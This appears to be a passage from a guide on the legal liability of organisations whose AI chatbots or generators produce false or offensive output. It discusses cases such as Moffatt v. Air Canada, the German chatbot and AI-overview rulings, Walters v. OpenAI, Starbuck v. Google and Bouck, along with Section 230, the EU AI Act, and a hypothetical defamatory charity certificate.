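| What participants read about | Ordinary algorithm's error | More human-like algorithm's error | Employees' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses at an investment firm, where the human-like program was called Charles | 4.25 | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Offensive posts in Twitter timelines, where the human-like program learned from data | 4.76 | 4.21 | 4.20 |

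In a third experiment, a university had wrongly rejected Asian-American applicants. Attitudes toward the university averaged 4.46 when an algorithm had used the wrong test scores, but 3.76 when it had misjudged the applicants' personalities. The average was 4.28 when employees had misjudged personalities, so on this subjective task the algorithm's error lowered attitudes more than the employees' error did.

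Srinivasan and Abi also found that people reacted more harshly when the algorithm's task was interactive. An AI generator has learned from data, responds to what a user types and writes something subjective, such as a tribute. Some generators also have a name, like Pak'nSave's Savey Meal-bot. In McCombs School of Business' *Sorry, Siri*, Srinivasan warns that a company takes a risk when it gives a program a name and a personality. A deployer should therefore expect people to react about as badly as if an employee had written the certificate.

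In these experiments, the company's own software or staff made the mistake, and no outsider was trying to embarrass the company. People who know a prankster chose the words might be more forgiving, or they might wonder why the company had not expected pranksters. The experiments also predate ChatGPT, and people who now use AI every day may judge its mistakes differently.

### Blaming a minority or a supplier

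"A small minority misused it" is probably true in most cases. The charity could say it honestly, since 99.5% of its submissions come from genuine supporters. But critics usually want to know why the form accepted the name, which the number of abusers doesn't explain.

Adidas also pointed to Twitter, and Meyer began his headline with "Adidas Blames Twitter". Blaming a supplier can become part of the news coverage, though one headline doesn't show that Adidas lost any customers because of the statement.

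The experiments described above tested neither defence. The researchers did study what a company can do after a mistake. Their summary, *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021), reports that consumers are less negative when technology supervises the algorithm, and advises companies to publicise such supervision. Srinivasan adds in the McCombs article that a company using human supervisors may be wiser not to publicise them.

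That finding is about what reassures people, which may differ from what works. A charity whose volunteers review its public page has no good reason to hide the review. The more useful lesson is that describing the repair specifically may help. The charity could say that its form accepted a name it should have rejected, and that software now checks each finished certificate before anyone can download it.

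### An offensive advertisement shown by mistake

Temu, an online marketplace, tried similar defences with the UK's advertising regulator, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA). In February 2025 its advertisement for a birthday card containing a very strong swear word appeared in a solitaire game rated suitable for children aged four and over. Temu said the word was on its blocklist, but a system upgrade had let the picture of the card bypass the usual checks. It also said Meta's algorithm had chosen the advertisement, and that Temu had removed it before the ASA made contact.

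The ASA accepted that the advertisement had appeared in error and acknowledged its removal. It still upheld the complaint, because the word was likely to cause serious and widespread offence in a game open to anyone. The rule concerns an advertisement's likely effect, so a good explanation of the fault did not change the outcome. The ASA has no power to fine advertisers, and it only told Temu not to show the advertisement again in that form.

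The same code covers companies' marketing on their own websites and social media accounts. A picture like Adidas's, which urged people to order a shirt, would probably count as marketing. A certificate that one supporter downloads probably would not, but a public page of certificates that also asks for donations might. In Temu's case nobody had set out to cause offence, so the ruling leaves open whether the ASA would be more lenient if a hostile user had tricked the deployer.

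### Chatbots on a company's own website

According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a bereaved customer, Jake Moffatt, that customers could claim a reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. The airline did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, and that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct rule.

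The tribunal called the first argument "a remarkable submission" and held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website. It also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether suitable terms would have protected it.

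Business Law Today points out that the decision came from a tribunal, not a court. The tribunal handles small claims in the Canadian province of British Columbia, and courts elsewhere need not follow its decisions. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires someone to lose money by relying on a careless statement. An employer who hired Priya Raman because of a false certificate might try a similar claim, but it would first have to show that the charity owed it a duty of care. Priya Raman did not rely on any such statement, so she would need a different claim, such as defamation.

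The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, a German appeal court, reached a similar result in May 2026. A cosmetic clinic's chatbot had described the clinic's two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title that neither doctor held (Eckert, *Liability for AI*, 2026). The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued. The court treated the chatbot's answers as the clinic's own conduct (Härting, *A chatbot gone astray*) and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party (DLA Piper, *The emerging common law of chatbots*, 2026). Under the order, which the association published, the clinic may call the doctors specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery only if they have completed the relevant training. It may not call them specialists in aesthetic medicine or aesthetic treatments at all.

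DLA Piper sees the two cases as signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the Hamm judgment as not final in June, with permission to appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so it is not yet a firm precedent. In both cases the user had asked an ordinary question, so neither decision dealt with abusive input.

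### Defamation in Germany

In the same month, Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making false statements about two publishing companies. People who searched for the publishers along with the German word for "scam" saw an AI-written overview that began with "Yes" and described fraudulent practices. Google's model had apparently confused the publishers with unrelated companies. One source it cited, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publishers.

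German law distinguishes between someone who makes a harmful statement and someone who only helps spread it. A search engine that lists other people's pages is normally in the second group and has to act only after it learns of an obvious violation. The Munich court put Google in the first group because the overview contained claims that none of the linked pages made, and because only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms.

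Google argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and could check the links. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally free its author from liability. It compared the overview to a front-page headline, which many people read without turning to the article.

Under German law, a court can order a deployer to stop making a statement without finding fault, so even a careful deployer can receive such an order. Each breach of the order against Google could cost the company up to €250,000. The ruling is a first-instance decision on an interim injunction, and a higher court may disagree with it. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, lists related decisions from Frankfurt and Hamburg and concludes that any company that communicates with the public through a generative system is now responsible for its output. This conclusion fits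 the direction of the German cases well, but it overstates how settled the law is while the Hamm appeal is open.

### Defamation in the United States

American courts have not agreed on how to treat false AI statements, and the two best-known rulings came at different stages of a lawsuit. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's claim after both sides had produced evidence. OpenAI had warned the person who received the false statement about accuracy, and the court found that a reasonable reader in that position would not have believed the statement.

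In July 2026, the Delaware Superior Court allowed a similar claim to continue in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Robby Starbuck, an American activist, lists 22 false outputs, including invented criminal convictions and accusations of sexual assault. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because of its disclaimers. The court refused to consider them yet because it did not know their wording, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them.

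At this stage the court had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true. It even accepted as possible his claim that Google's AI had reported giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google may well show later that the AI made up the number, so the ruling is a poor guide to whether Starbuck will win.

Starbuck's case is also harder to prove than Priya Raman's would be. Because the parties treat him as a public figure, he must prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A private person in the US can generally win by proving negligence. In England and Wales, the main hurdle is showing that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the person's reputation.

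Lost business can make the harm easier to prove. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says customers cancelled contracts after a Google AI overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, the company is suing for more than $100 million. A federal court sent the case back to the state courts in January 2026.

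### Text that a user and a model wrote together

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives American websites a defence that Canadian and German ones lack. Under it, a court may not treat a website as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. With a generator, it is hard to decide who provided what, because the law's definition of a provider includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content (Tushnet, 2026, *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*). In California and the other western states of the Ninth Circuit, a website loses the protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

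On 24 March 2026, a California judge decided two cases about investment scams advertised on Facebook. Goldman (2026) compares them in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. In *Bouck*, the victims alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text and made some of the images. The judge refused to apply Section 230 because the wording, though inspired by the scammers, was "still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' own advertisements, and Section 230 protected Meta.

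The distinction fits slot-filling generators well. If a visitor types "Tom Reed stole cash" and the charity's software prints it unchanged, the visitor wrote the accusation and the charity has a reasonable argument for protection. If the template is a poster announcing that somebody stole from the till, and the visitor types only "Tom Reed", the charity supplied the accusation and its argument is weak. Its argument is also weak if the visitor types only a name and the model invents a theft.

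*Bouck* is a fragile precedent, however. The judge had decided only that the claim could proceed, and in June he dismissed it under a federal law that bars many state-law claims about false statements in securities sales. The argument that Meta helped create the advertisements had defeated its Section 230 defense, but it also brought the case under that law. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, call *Bouck*'s treatment of AI text unprecedented. But Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that courts are becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI early in a case. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees that it does not cover a chatbot's own output, according to Reason.

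An alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring cites a 2024 decision that a website kept its protection when it used generative AI for moderation. A charity that uses a model only to reject abusive names is therefore in a better legal position than one whose model writes the tributes. The firm's later alert, *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), advises companies to keep features that generate new content clearly separate from those that only recommend what users have posted.

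A deployer that loses this argument early may have to pay for the rest of the case before it can appeal. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) describes an August ruling against Meta to that effect. For a small charity, the cost of defending a claim could matter more than its chances of winning.

### Names, faces and personal data

A certificate can infringe someone's rights even if it says nothing false. Many US states let people object when a business uses their name or picture in advertising without permission. The UK has no general right of this kind, but in 2015 the singer Rihanna won a case against the clothing chain Topshop over a T-shirt because buyers might have thought she had endorsed it. A tool that prints any typed name beside "is proud to support our appeal" can produce an endorsement that the person never gave.

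The *Suddeth* plaintiffs are in a similar position, since the scammers used their likenesses to promote investments. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* that Meta was again relying on Section 230. American appeal courts disagree about whether that law blocks state-law claims over a person's name or likeness.

Priya Raman can also use data protection law in the UK and the EU. A certificate about her is personal data, so she can ask the charity to correct or erase it. This is a quicker way to get it removed than a defamation claim because she would not need to prove that it damaged her reputation. The Munich publishers could not use these rules because they protect only people.

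For posted certificates, the charity can avoid most of these problems by publishing each one only after the person named agrees. It could ask supporters by email, using an address it already holds.

### Labels under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, pictures, sound or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, meaning AI-made pictures, sound or video that resemble real people, places or events and could pass as genuine. AI-written text needs a visible label only when it informs the public about matters of public interest, and even then not if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

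Most tributes would not need a visible label under these rules, but a realistic AI video of a politician greeting a named voter would. The Swedish party's video is harder to classify because ordinary software probably put the name on real footage. A deployer should also check whether it is a provider. Under the Act, an organisation is a provider if it has an AI system developed and offers it under its own name, so a charity with its own branded generator might have both sets of duties.

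These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that providers of generators already on the market have until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks. Deployers can find the final date for their tool in the amended Act.

Labeling a false statement as AI-generated does not make it lawful. Putting "Made with AI" under a false accusation of theft would satisfy a duty to disclose AI, but the accusation would remain. The Munich court noted that the Act gives people a right to complain to a regulator in addition to their existing claims.

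### What the provider's terms pass on

Model providers' standard terms usually leave the deployer responsible for how it uses the model. They typically require the deployer to follow the provider's usage policy, make its users do the same, and check output before relying on it. Providers can suspend a deployer that breaks these terms, so one persistent abuser could cause the deployer to lose access to the model.

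Some providers promise to cover their business customers' costs if somebody claims that the output infringes copyright, but these promises would rarely help with a certificate that defames a supporter. Before launch, the charity should find out whether the provider, an outside developer or its own insurer would pay for a defamation claim, since it's possible that none of them would.

These contracts bind only the parties to them. Priya Raman never agreed to the provider's terms, so they cannot stop her from suing the provider, the charity or both. The terms may determine which of the two ultimately pays.

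### What disclaimers and user terms can do

A disclaimer works best on the person who reads it before relying on the text. In *Walters*, that person was the user who asked ChatGPT a question. A certificate often reaches someone who never visited the website, so a warning beside the form does little to protect the charity. The Munich court also noted that the overview's text did not indicate that it might be unreliable.

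A disclaimer's wording matters as much as its position. An employer who reads "AI can make mistakes" won't know which part of a certificate to doubt. "This certificate expresses thanks. It is not a record of work, training or background checks" is clearer, and would make it harder for the employer to argue that they had reasonably relied on the certificate as proof of 200 hours' work. A disclaimer like this would do little to soften an accusation of theft.

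User terms can forbid visitors from entering other people's names without permission, give the charity the right to delete a certificate, and support a claim against someone who breaks the rules. But an anonymous teenager is unlikely to have read them or to be able to pay damages. In the UK, a business cannot use its terms to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, which matters more for recipe tools than for certificate generators.

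Rules for users do not usually become promises by the deployer. In *Bouck*, scam victims argued that Meta had broken its contract because its terms banned fraudulent advertisements. The judge rejected this argument because the terms placed the duty on users. Meta had described its own efforts against fraud only as aims. A charity that writes "we check every certificate" makes a much more definite claim, and should write this only if it is true.

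### A false certificate about Priya Raman

Suppose a former colleague types Priya Raman's name into the charity's form. The model ignores its instructions and writes, "Thank you, Priya, for repaying the money you took." The output check misses the sentence, and the colleague sends the certificate to a company that has just offered Priya a job. The company withdraws the offer. If the job paid £2,500 a month and she takes four months to find another, she loses £10,000 in pay, apart from any harm to her reputation.

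The colleague is partly to blame for forwarding a statement they knew to be false, but they typed only an ordinary name. The charity's position would be different if the colleague had typed the accusation.

| | The colleague typed the accusation | The model wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The charity may be liable only after notice, unless readers would think it had adopted the words | Probably the charity's own statement, if the recent rulings survive |
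| United States | The charity can argue that Section 230 protects it | The charity's Section 230 defence is weak under *Bouck* |
| Claim against the colleague | For writing and sending it | For sending it |
| Awkward question for the charity | Why did the form accept a sentence as a name? | Why did a thank-you need text that nobody had read? |

To show it took reasonable care, the charity would need its test results, the prompt that banned claims about supporters, and the record of this certificate. Without that record, it may be unable to prove what the colleague typed.

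What the charity does after she complains could matter as much as the original mistake. Starbuck says he warned Google before it produced the statements he is suing over, and the Delaware court accepted that ignored warnings could help prove his case. The Munich publishers complained by letter and email on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. A similar overview appeared on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

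The charity should therefore accept her complaint however it arrives and disable the certificate the same day. With her permission, it should then write to the company that withdrew the offer, stating plainly that software generated the sentence and that the charity has no evidence she took any money. "We apologise for any offence" would not be enough, because the company might still believe the accusation. A prompt correction might even save the job offer, and with it most of the £10,000.
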